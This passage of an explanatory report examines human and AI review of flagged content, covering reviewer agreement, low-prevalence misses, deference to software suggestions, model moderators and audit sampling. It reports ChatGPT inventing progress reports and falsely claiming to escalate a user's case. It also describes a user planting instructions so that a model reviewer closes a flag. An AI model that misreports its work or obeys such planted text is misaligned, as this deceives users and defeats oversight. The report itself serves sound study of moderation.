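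Reducing the number of questions is probably the most effective change, because Waymo can't hire and train assistants during a blackout. But it also removes some human checks that might have prevented mistakes at junctions. Waymo is relying on its software to handle dark signals well enough without those checks, and the 7,000 successful crossings are decent evidence that it can.

A company can also plan for times when no remote assistant answers. Aurora says its trucks should then make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer cars available when they are overstretched. The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that what a car does while it waits should affect whether it counts as fully self-driving. A car that can move out of the way on its own depends much less on remote staff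 than one that stops in a junction.

### Whether the cars need less help over time

Waymo argues that its staff won't have to grow as fast as its fleet. It told Markey that improvements to its software had "materially reduced" the rate of requests per mile, and that it expects the rate to keep falling. If the cars drive twice as far but send half as many requests per mile, the same number of assistants can handle the work.

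This is plausible, partly because companies can use the assistants' answers to improve the software. But Waymo withheld the figures as trade secrets, and Markey's office found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles get help. Waymo also argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its software, since so many turn out to be unnecessary. It could address that objection by publishing how often a car couldn't continue until someone replied.

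Motional provided the only figures that bear on the trend. About 90 per cent of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, but only about 6 per cent did by early 2026. The software must have become better at driving round obstacles relative to everything else, but these shares don't show whether the cars needed less help per mile. For example, if there were 100 requests in 2022, about 10 concerned other problems. If that number stayed at 10, the total would have fallen to about 11, but if it rose to 94, the total would still be 100.

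A large fall in the average rate of requests may not help much in an emergency. Suppose all 829 cars sent one question at the same moment, and each of 70 assistants took 30 seconds per answer. The last car would wait about six minutes, even if no car in any other city needed help. If Waymo had halved its staff because requests on ordinary days had halved, the wait would be about 12 minutes. Waymo says its staffing will follow the rate of requests, so it needs spare capacity, or a reliable way to bring in more people, for days when hundreds of cars have the same problem.

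### Overload that people can see

In San Francisco, the service was suspended about an hour after requests surged, and passengers, bus drivers and the fire department all knew something was wrong. OpenAI's reported backlog of disturbing conversations lasted for months, and the public learned of it from journalists. ChatGPT's users have no way to notice such a backlog, because the number of flags waiting for a reviewer doesn't affect how quickly it replies.

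The two companies also have different incentives. Waymo has a commercial reason to keep its queue short, because a stationary taxi earns nothing and annoys a passenger. OpenAI loses nothing from an unread flag unless somebody gets hurt and the public finds out that the company had a warning.

Visible failures also attract regulators. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo kept its figures on the stoppages confidential at a conference in January. Three weeks later, the company published the number of stops. From July 2026, a California law requires robotaxi companies to let emergency workers reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. Missy Cummings of George Mason University has called for rules on remote assistance itself, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness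 During Crises* (2025).

People who see a stopped driverless car can't always tell why it stopped. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymos got stuck in San Francisco traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power. The incident resembled the December failure, but there is no evidence that the remote assistants were overloaded. The mayor responded by asking for statewide standards for driverless cars during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules* (2026).

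When a hurried assistant gives a wrong answer, it is harder to spot than a slow one because the car drives on, as it did past the school bus. Counting stopped cars would miss this kind of overload, so a robotaxi company has to check its assistants' answers afterwards, much as an AI company has to check its reviewers' decisions.

An AI company could make its reviewers' overload visible by pausing every flagged account until a person had reviewed it. In the earlier example of threats among 1.2 billion users, 60 reviewers working at the medium threshold would leave about 110,000 people locked out after the first week, nearly all of them harmless. At the high threshold, the number would be about 2,000. Many customers would still be angry, but their complaints would alert the company long before a backlog had grown for months.

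## How accurate human and model reviewers are

A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation in time can still misjudge it. Companies can't easily tell how often this happens, because the only way to check most decisions is to ask someone else, who may also be wrong. Researchers usually start by giving several people the same items and measuring how often they agree.

### How often reviewers agree

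Tonneau and colleagues recruited 36 annotators for a study of hate speech on Twitter. They had 540,000 tweets labelled as hateful, offensive or neutral, each by three annotators working independently. The annotators followed Twitter's policy, which counted an insult as hateful only if it attacked a protected group, such as people of a particular religion or nationality.

A simple percentage would make their agreement look better than it was, because so few tweets are hateful. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 flags and each finds 20 credible threats, but only 5 threats appear on both lists. They agree on 970 flags, or 97 per cent, even though they disagree about most of the threats. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

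*kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

Kappa is 1 if reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance. Two people who each picked 20 of the 1,000 flags at random would agree on about 96.1 per cent of them, so kappa in this example is only about 0.23.

The tweet annotators had a kappa of 0.50, which researchers usually call moderate. Across the eight languages, kappa averaged 0.71 for adult content but only 0.25 for scams, although annotators agreed on more than 97 per cent of tweets in both cases. In one analysis of 423 tweets that at least one annotator had labelled hateful, all three had done so for only 103. When one annotator called a tweet hateful, a given colleague agreed about 59 per cent of the time, so the label a borderline post receives depends a good deal on who reviews it.

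*Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) gives the usual standards for Krippendorff's alpha, a closely related statistic, as 0.8 for reliable data and 0.67 for tentative conclusions. The tweet labels would meet neither standard, and the ratings that OpenAI's clinicians gave ChatGPT's answers probably would not either. The clinicians agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if they rejected half the answers, and 0.31 to 0.45 if they rejected 30 per cent.

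Having several people review each case would reduce luck's effect on decisions, but it would take more work. *Venire* (2024), a study of volunteer moderators in online communities, notes that one person makes most decisions because teams are short of time. It proposes software that predicts which cases moderators would disagree about and sends only those to a panel. If a tenth of flags went to three reviewers instead of one, the total work would rise by 20 per cent.

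But disagreement can't explain most of the hate that stays online. About 80 per cent of the hateful tweets were still up five months after they were posted. Tweets that all three annotators had called hateful were no more likely to be gone (20.4 per cent) than those that only one had (21.3 per cent). If Twitter's moderators had read most of these tweets and struggled only with the borderline ones, the clear cases should have disappeared more often. It seems likelier that nobody at Twitter looked at most of them.

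### When there is no agreed answer

Experts can disagree even more than the tweet annotators did. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use the same scoring guide to rate 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists' intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the replies rather than the raters, was between 0.09 and 0.30. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists agreed most about attention disorders and least about suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most damage.

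Some reviewers scored higher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. This wasn't due to carelessness, since the differences were consistent and each reviewer explained a coherent approach in interviews. Some put safety first, some gave priority to keeping the user engaged, and some paid most attention to culture.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports higher agreement among clinicians. They rated simulated conversations about suicide using a structured guide called VERA-MH, and were consistent with one another most of the time. VERA-MH focuses on how a chatbot detects and responds to suicide risk, which may be easier to agree on than the broader qualities in the other study.

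How to resolve a disagreement between reviewers depends on its cause. If they disagree about whether the man with the rifle named a date, one of them has made a mistake and a third reader can settle it. But a third reader only adds another opinion when the disagreement is about whether a chatbot should urge a suicidal user to ring a helpline or keep him talking. Averaging the scores can produce a standard that none of the experts holds. In such cases the company has to choose an approach and write it down, and a reviewer's accuracy then means how faithfully they apply it.

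The decision to refer a user to the police has a right answer in principle, because the user either will or won't attack someone. But the company rarely learns which, and reviewers who agree can all be wrong. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that clinical judgement predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance, even though the clinicians could usually talk to the patient.

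### Why people miss rare threats

In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Trained professionals have the same problem. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, so that only about 1 per cent of the scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans, half of which showed cancer, in a single session and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal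 work were found by all six readers.

The six knew that the later session was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. Still, they should have been more motivated when they thought real patients were involved.

One explanation for missed rare targets is that people who rarely find anything become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target, and stop looking sooner. This is often sensible, since most ambiguous items aren't targets when targets are rare. Attention also drifts. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 members of the public and concluded that mind wandering was the main cause of the misses.

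A queue of possible threats can easily be as lopsided as the 1 per cent condition. In the earlier example with 1.2 billion users and a medium threshold, the classifier flagged 1,140 real threats a week among about 121,000 flags, and missed 60. If reviewers read every flag but missed 30 per cent of the real threats, they would wrongly dismiss 342, nearly six times as many as the classifier missed. If they missed 7 per cent, they would dismiss 80. A more precise classifier would raise the share of real threats in the queue, which could make reviewers more accurate as well as saving them time.

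These experiments are only a rough guide to a review queue, so the 30 per cent figure is a reason for caution rather than a prediction for chat reviewers. A radiologist has to find a small abnormality in a complicated picture, while a chat reviewer may see the worrying sentence already highlighted and only have to decide what it means. But someone reading a long conversation also has to search it, and expecting to find nothing could affect judgements about text as it does judgements about scans.

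The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was giving people short bursts in which targets were common, with feedback on their answers, but this also produced more false alarms. An AI company could try this by starting each shift with past cases whose outcome it knows.

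Evans and colleagues suggest that planting known cases in the normal workflow could also serve as a routine quality check. An AI company could use this to estimate its reviewers' recall, which it can't do from appeals.

### Deference to the software's suggestion

Reviewers rarely see a case cold. A flag already suggests that something is wrong, and some systems add a score or a recommended decision.

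In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to about 46 per cent, so expertise reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but didn't eliminate it.

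There is less direct evidence about moderators. *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026) reviews research on people and software making moderation decisions together. It identifies 14 factors that influence whether the person's involvement is meaningful, but notes that researchers don't yet understand them well enough.

When most flags are false alarms, reviewers may defer to a flag that suggests danger, but a reviewer who has dismissed the last hundred flags has learned to distrust them. If a model reads the case first and recommends dismissal, deference to the model and the rarity of real threats both favour dismissing it, and a threat the model wrongly cleared becomes much harder to catch. Reviewers could record their own decision before they see the model's, though this would reduce the time the recommendation saves.

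### School monitoring alerts

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle to scan what pupils write on school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. An Associated Press investigation, *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), found that Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms about homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

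Precision of just over a third is far higher than the 0.9 per cent in the threat example, presumably because the alerts cover many milder concerns. Officials could also check with a teacher or the pupil, which a reviewer at an AI company can't do. The officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The figures can't show how many pupils in danger it missed.

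Human judgement gave much less protection in a Tennessee case. A 13-year-old girl's friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, and she replied with a joke about killing "all the Mexico's" on Thursday. The school's Gaggle software flagged the joke, and police arrested her before the morning was over. Her mother says the girl was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the product is meant to help staff intervene before a problem reaches the police, and that the school hadn't used it that way.

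Anyone who read the earlier messages could have seen that the girl was answering a taunt. But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to tell the police immediately about any threat of mass violence against a school. Such a law can make a reviewer's accuracy almost irrelevant, because staff may feel obliged to report a threat they don't think is real.

Counts of alerts can't be compared between districts. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and 72 of those cases led to involuntary hospitalisation. In Vancouver, Washington, about 10 per cent of pupils were the subject of an alert in a single year, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by The Associated Press and The Seattle Times. That is roughly 80 times Polk County's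 annual rate per pupil. The difference probably has more to do with settings and which alerts each district counted than with how pupils behaved.

### Time, distress and language

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) cites earlier research in which commercial moderators often had 10 to 30 seconds for a decision. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, someone can read about 80 words in 20 seconds, which may be enough for a social media post. Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words and would take about 67 hours to read. A reviewer of a conversation that long has to rely on excerpts or a summary, and if software picks the excerpts, the reviewer can't correct for what it leaves out.

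Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. Nearly a quarter were in moderate to severe distress, and a third had symptoms associated with clinical depression. Moderators who saw distressing content every day were worse off than those who saw it less often. The survey didn't test their accuracy, so it can't show whether distressed moderators make more mistakes. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites research finding that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgement.

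The moderators in the survey had been in the job for about 21 months on average. High turnover could make decisions less consistent, since new reviewers have to learn how colleagues handle cases that the policy leaves unclear. Inconsistent decisions can affect a company's published figures, as happened at Meta in 2025 when changes to reviewer training altered how people labelled samples.

*Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* reports that moderators judged headlines they had seen before to be more accurate than new ones, whether or not the headlines were true. Prompting moderators to think about accuracy protected them from this effect, and such a prompt takes almost no effort to add.

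Reviewers may also need local knowledge, even when they speak the language. In the Twitter study, kappa was 0.65 for Turkish but only 0.36 for Spanish, which people speak in many countries with different slang and politics. It was 0.42 for English tweets from anywhere, but between 0.50 and 0.64 for English tweets from a single country. Differences in the tweets themselves may explain some of this. A company that sends all its flagged Spanish posts to one office may lose accuracy without noticing, because the office still returns a decision on every post.

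### People and models on the same videos

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with professional reviewers. The researchers work at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid appearing beside unsuitable content. The models and reviewers judged whether each of 1,500 social media videos, in a dozen languages, contained drugs, alcohol or tobacco, showed death, injury or war, or was aimed at children. They judged at most the first minute of each video. The last column divides the published totals by the number of videos.

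| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Cost per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | 98% | 97% | 65 cents |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 98% | 4 cents |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 87% | 95% | 2 cents |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86% | 96% | 2 cents |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | 28 cents |
| GPT-4o mini | 92% | 85% | 2 cents |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 87% | 86% | 31 cents |

The best Gemini model caught as much as the human reviewers did at about a seventeenth of the cost, but it wrongly flagged many more videos. GPT-4o wrongly flagged fewer videos but caught only 64 per cent of the videos showing death, injury or war.

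The comparison makes the human reviewers look somewhat more accurate than they are. A senior colleague measured their accuracy by checking a sample of their reviews, and may have been inclined to accept the decisions already made. More than half the videos were positive, so the reviewers also didn't have to stay alert for something rare.

That balance also makes precision much higher than it would be in a real queue. The results imply that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged about 23 per cent of the harmless videos and human reviewers about 2.4 per cent. If only one video in 100 were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 4 per cent for Gemini and 29 per cent for human reviewers.

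All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and today's models are far stronger. Tonneau and colleagues tested a more recent one, GPT-5.1, on a realistic mix of tweets. It caught most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many that weren't hateful, and it did particularly badly in non-European languages. Human annotators agreed only moderately on the same task, so part of the difficulty comes from the policy rather than the model.

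Models are more consistent than human reviewers. In the VERA-MH study, they gave very similar ratings when they judged the same conversation several times, and the model judge's ratings also matched the clinicians' well. With model reviewers, decisions about users would depend less on who was on shift, but a consistent reviewer also repeats its mistakes.

Models also seem better at recognising a dangerous conversation than at judging one reply within it. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge conversations between chatbots and simulated users. The judge gave a conversation known to be high-risk a higher score than one known to be low-risk 98 per cent of the time. For individual replies, its scores correlated at only 0.49 with those of 27 clinicians. The clinicians' disagreements with one another may account for some of that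 gap. The high-risk and low-risk conversations were also clear-cut examples, which are easier to judge than the doubtful cases that fill a review queue.

### Where models fail, and why they fail together

Many of the models' errors come from taking words at face value. Some models in the Zefr study mistook a video about a "grass dealer", a lawn care company, for one about drugs. In the Twitter study, models also flagged people who were only quoting or mentioning a hateful remark.

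The same difficulty arises when a group uses an old insult affectionately about itself. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested moderation software on reclaimed slurs. Llama Guard 3, a model built for moderation, largely classified friendly and hostile uses the same way. Specialised moderation models did no better overall than general-purpose ones. Irony poses a similar problem, because the writer doesn't mean the words literally. Such mistakes mostly affect the people a hate speech policy is supposed to protect.

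*Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises a Guardian report in which Meta employees said that, in daily use, the company's new AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongly take down posts. Meta again pointed to the 13 per cent average improvement in its tests, but an average could hide worse results in smaller languages.

Long conversations are hard to review because, according to OpenAI, signs of danger can be subtle, spread across messages or "buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". A model can read Brooks's million words far faster than a person could, in sections if necessary. But if it judges each section separately, it can miss a pattern that only emerges over several weeks.

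A company can use a second model to catch the first one's errors, but this works well only if the two fail on different cases. Two models that each miss 10 per cent of threats will together miss only 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but still 10 per cent if they always miss the same ones.

Models from different companies have a lot in common because they learn from much of the same internet text, by similar methods, and sometimes from one another's output. All six models in the Zefr study classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, probably because of the word "addiction". All six also failed to recognise a children's story told by someone in a furry animal costume as content for children. The human reviewers got both right, but they misclassified a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, which every model classified correctly.

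Levi and colleagues picked these videos as illustrations, so the videos don't show how often models get the same case wrong. A company could measure this by taking a sample of its own flagged cases with known answers and counting how often two reviewers are wrong about the same one. A person who makes more mistakes than the second model could still be a better check on the first model, if the person's mistakes are on different cases from the first model's.

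## Moving review work to models, and what still needs a person

A model reviewer is a language model that reads a flagged item and applies a written policy to it. It costs little and can start as soon as a flag arrives, so a company with more flags than its staff can read has good reason to use one, even if a second model would repeat some of its mistakes.

The model returns a decision on each flag, usually with written reasons. Software can then close flags the model marks as harmless, impose minor penalties for obvious violations, and pass doubtful or serious cases to a person.

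The earlier example of threats among 1.2 billion users gives an idea of how much this could help. At the medium threshold, the classifier produced 121,140 flags a week, of which 1,140 were real threats. To use invented rates, suppose a model reads every flag, closes about 92 per cent of the harmless ones and mistakenly closes 5 per cent of the threats.

| | People read flags as they arrive | A model reads them first |
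|---|---|---|
| Flags that need a person | 121,140 | 11,140 |
| Reviewers needed to read them all | 673 | 62 |
| Threats that a team of 60 gets to read | 102 | 1,050 |
| Threats that the model wrongly closes | 0 | 57 |

Missing 57 threats a week is serious, but without the model, a team of 60 would leave more than 1,000 unread. The argument for a model reviewer is much weaker at a company willing to hire all 673 people.

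### From GPT-4 to Safety Reasoner

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) proposed an early way to move review work to a model. Policy experts write a rule and label a small set of examples. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasoning, look for ambiguities in the rule and rewrite it. They repeat this until they are satisfied, and can then use GPT-4's labels to train a smaller, cheaper model. OpenAI said the method cut the time needed for a policy change from months to hours.

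GPT-4 did better than lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones, according to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*. OpenAI recommended that people keep checking the results and spend the time they saved on difficult cases.

By October 2025, OpenAI was using a model called Safety Reasoner in its own products. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that OpenAI trained the model by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, a small, high-recall classifier first flags relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then checks that content against a detailed policy. OpenAI often launches a product with a strict policy, then adjusts the policy after seeing how people use the product.

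This reasoning took up as much as 16 per cent of the total computing power in some launches. To avoid slowing the chat, OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background, so a user may see a bad reply before the software intervenes.

In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), Safety Reasoner was right on 52.2 per cent of items, and the larger of the two open models on 46.3 per cent. These scores understate how accurately the models apply a single policy, because OpenAI gave them several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model applied every one correctly. With five policies and independent errors, for example, a model that was right 88 per cent of the time on each policy would get about 53 per cent of items entirely right. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, and it has released much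 stronger models since.

Unlike a person, a model reviewer may also follow instructions contained in the text it reviews. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make the open models write "access granted" when their operator had forbidden it. The larger model resisted 73 per cent of the time and the smaller one 51 per cent. These tests used ordinary chat, not moderation, so they only suggest a risk. But the man asking about the rifle could add a line telling any model that reviews the conversation to mark it as fiction and close the flag. A human reviewer might believe he was writing fiction, but wouldn't treat the line as an order.

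Companies are often vague about whether a model can close a flag by itself. OpenAI, for instance, uses reasoning models to help produce flags but doesn't say whether a model dismisses some before staff see them.

### Ending chats automatically

Under OpenAI's October 2026 plan, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat with a user who seems fixated on violence. OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens several times, according to *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. OpenAI hasn't said how many ended chats lead to a pause, how long it lasts, or whether a person confirms it. Bot Mutiny noted that the company's first Community Safety Report will cover the second half of 2026, so it could include early figures.

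The main advantage of using models for review is speed. OpenAI's reviewers opened one conversation about a planned school shooting only after the planned date, whereas software can end such a chat within seconds. But ending the chat only stops ChatGPT from contributing to an attack. The user can open another company's chatbot, and unless a reviewer also sees the flag, nobody will warn the intended victims.

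Ending a chat can also hurt the user. Some people have violent thoughts that frighten them and that they don't want to act on. If a chatbot suddenly stops talking to them, it could confirm their worst fears about themselves.

If the software ended chats at the medium threshold in the threat example, it would cut off about 120,000 harmless users a week. If mistakes were random, waiting for repeated signs before pausing an account would prevent many of them, since only one in 100 million harmless users, or about 12 people worldwide, would be flagged in two particular weeks. But many mistakes won't be random. A thriller writer's next chapter is likely to be as violent as the last, so the software may wrongly flag both. Having a person read the conversations before a pause would protect these users better than waiting for another flag.

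OpenAI took a similar approach to child abuse material in November. In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, it announced interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. ChatGPT may warn people who look for such material, and OpenAI may suspend or permanently remove those who persist, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026).

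### Policies, new harms and appeals

A model can draft a policy and find gaps in it, but someone at the company has to decide what the policy should allow. For example, deciding whether a user may write a detailed revenge fantasy about a real former boss means choosing between the user's freedom and the boss's safety, and more data about revenge fantasies wouldn't settle that choice.

Small companies can now borrow these choices. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-made policies for developers to use with gpt-oss-safeguard. These could greatly help a firm with no safety staff, but any mistake in a policy spreads to every app that copies it. Human moderators who find a rule unclear may disagree with one another or ask a question, as one of the Kenyan labellers did. A model may apply one interpretation to every case, so nobody notices that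 the rule is unclear.

Models have become more useful for finding harms that nobody had thought to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses models, called AI judges, to read past conversations from users whose settings allow it. The judges look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong, and group similar problems. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

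In one of these conversations, ChatGPT had repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background and invented progress reports. This closely resembles the false claims it made to Allan Brooks about escalating his case. In another, it had helped a user write increasingly intense pleas for money that may have been part of a romance scam. The judges found the second conversation partly by luck, because they mistook the distress in the pleas for the user's own.

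The judges also detected known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without being told what to look for. OpenAI compared the judges' severity scores with labels from human experts, and newer models matched the experts more closely than older ones did. This is good evidence that models can help detect problems, a job that OpenAI's leaders had partly left to chance in 2025, when they learned of users' delusions from strange emails.

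But a search for unhappy users will tend to miss people who are pleased with the chatbot while it harms them. Brooks spent weeks believing he had made a historic discovery, and his mood may have looked excellent for much of that time. To find cases like his, a person has to realise that a delighted user can also be in trouble and tell the models to look for such users.

Appeals still need a person, because a model that rereads the same conversation under the same policy will probably reach the same decision. A person may notice what the model misunderstood or ask the user for an explanation. The model's written reasons can't replace this review. OpenAI warns that they can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy, so a company that copied them into its reply could give the user a false explanation.

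Having people read every appeal would take less work than having them read every flag. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. At 10 minutes each, about 85 full-time reviewers could have read them all.

### How many decisions to check

A company that lets a model close flags needs to know how often it is wrong, and the obvious method is to have people check a random sample. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions contain no errors is:

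*(1 − p)ⁿ*

For a small error rate *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* decisions falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A company that checks *n* decisions and finds no errors can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Decisions checked, with no errors found | The error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
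| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A team of 60 working on nothing else, at 10 minutes per case, would need 28 weeks to check 300,000 decisions. If the team found a single error, it would have to check about 474,000 decisions to support the same conclusion. The company might also change the model or the policy before the team finished, in which case the result would apply only to the old version.

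The rule assumes that the checkers are always right. If they miss 30 per cent of the model's errors, the number of clean checks needed rises from 300,000 to about 430,000. Checkers who wrongly dispute 1 per cent of correct decisions would raise 3,000 false objections in 300,000 cases, and the company would need more people to review those objections.

A low error rate can also be misleading. In the threat example, the model closed 110,000 flags in a week and was right about 99.95 per cent of them, but the other 57 were real threats. If the company checked 1,000 of those closures at random, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding no missed threats, and could then truthfully report a perfect audit for that week.

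Targeted sampling concentrates checks where errors are likely, such as closures with borderline scores, accounts with several earlier flags, languages in which the model performs badly, and cases where a second model reaches a different result. Suppose a second model reaches a different result on 5,000 of the 110,000 closures, and those 5,000 include 50 of the 57 missed threats. Reviewers who read all 5,000 would find those 50, compared with two or three if they read 5,000 closures chosen at random.

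Both models misread the other seven threats, so reviewing only the cases where the models disagree will never find them. Reviewers also can't use a targeted sample to estimate how many threats were missed, because the rule of three applies only to random samples. Even if they then checked a random 1,000 of the remaining 105,000 closures and found no threats, they could conclude only that there were probably fewer than about 315 missed threats.

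Planting known threats in the queue is a cheaper way to measure recall. If the model catches all of 300 planted threats, it probably misses fewer than 1 per cent of similar threats. But the company can plant only the kinds of threat it already knows about, so it still needs some random checks.

### Reports to the child protection clearing house

When software sends out reports that nobody has checked, it can leave someone else to check them. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes companies' reports of child sexual abuse material to police, began counting reports connected with generative AI in 2023. The total has grown enormously since then.

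| Year | Reports connected with generative AI |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 |
| 2024 | 67,000 |
| 2025 | 1.5 million |

About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* came from Amazon, which had scanned the data it was collecting to train AI models. Riana Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, explained that Amazon's software had matched the files to known images of real victims. The 22-fold rise in these figures in one year therefore doesn't mean that AI-made abuse images rose 22-fold. Amazon counted 1,120,171 reports of suspected material in 2025, and only 26,500 of confirmed material.

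NCMEC says the reports from Amazon's AI services contained no information that police could act on. The head of its tipline called the volume "really an outlier" and said it raised questions about where the data came from, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Keeping the images out of the training data was worthwhile, but a report without a source or a suspect does little to help the child in the picture.

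Excluding Amazon's reports, the 2025 figure still includes more than 182,000 reports about people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material, or who used AI with an existing abuse file. About 133,000 other reports mentioned AI but included no explanation of its role.

OpenAI's own reports also rose, from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to TechStory. The latest half-yearly figure, 126,597, is 69 per cent higher than that. More users, image uploads and better detection could all have contributed. The figures don't count offenders, because OpenAI may submit several reports about the same user or file.

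OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that human experts review possible abuse only after a classifier has flagged it. If there are signs that a child is still being abused, staff investigate further and send NCMEC an additional report. Investigators can use such a report far more easily than a file match alone.

Many companies send much less useful reports. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists 12 companies, including Amazon's AI services, Character.AI's parent company and xAI, for which more than half of reports lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. NCMEC says Amazon and xAI improved considerably in early 2026, so some of the problem could be fixed by filling in reports better.

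NCMEC received 21.3 million reports from all sources in 2025 and identified more than 53,000 of them, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. Its staff and software have to find those reports among the rest, much as OpenAI's reviewers have to find real threats among false alarms. NCMEC labelled 14.6 million files that year, or 40,000 a day. The Washington Times (2026) reported that false positives waste investigators' time, and that Senator Charles Grassley had written to companies about the quality of their reports.

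NCMEC staff also do labelling that companies could have done. Between 2023 and 2025 they identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies had marked just over 11,000. Investigators need to know whether a picture shows a real child they might be able to rescue.

### When police need a warrant

In the United States, a report can also be harder for police to use if no employee has looked at the file. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but police can generally repeat a search that a private company has made, as long as they don't go further. Courts disagree about whether police go further when they open a file that the company's software has only matched by its hash.

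In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known abuse images. Google reported them without any employee opening them, and an investigator then viewed them without a warrant. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the investigator had needed a warrant, because he learned more from viewing the images than Google had known. A California state court had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier in a case against the same defendant.

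Other federal appeals courts had accepted warrantless viewing in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and *United States v. Miller* (2020). They reasoned that a hash match is so reliable that opening the file mostly confirms what the police already know. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), a federal appeals court in New York agreed with *Wilson* that the police needed a warrant, but allowed the evidence because they had acted in good faith.

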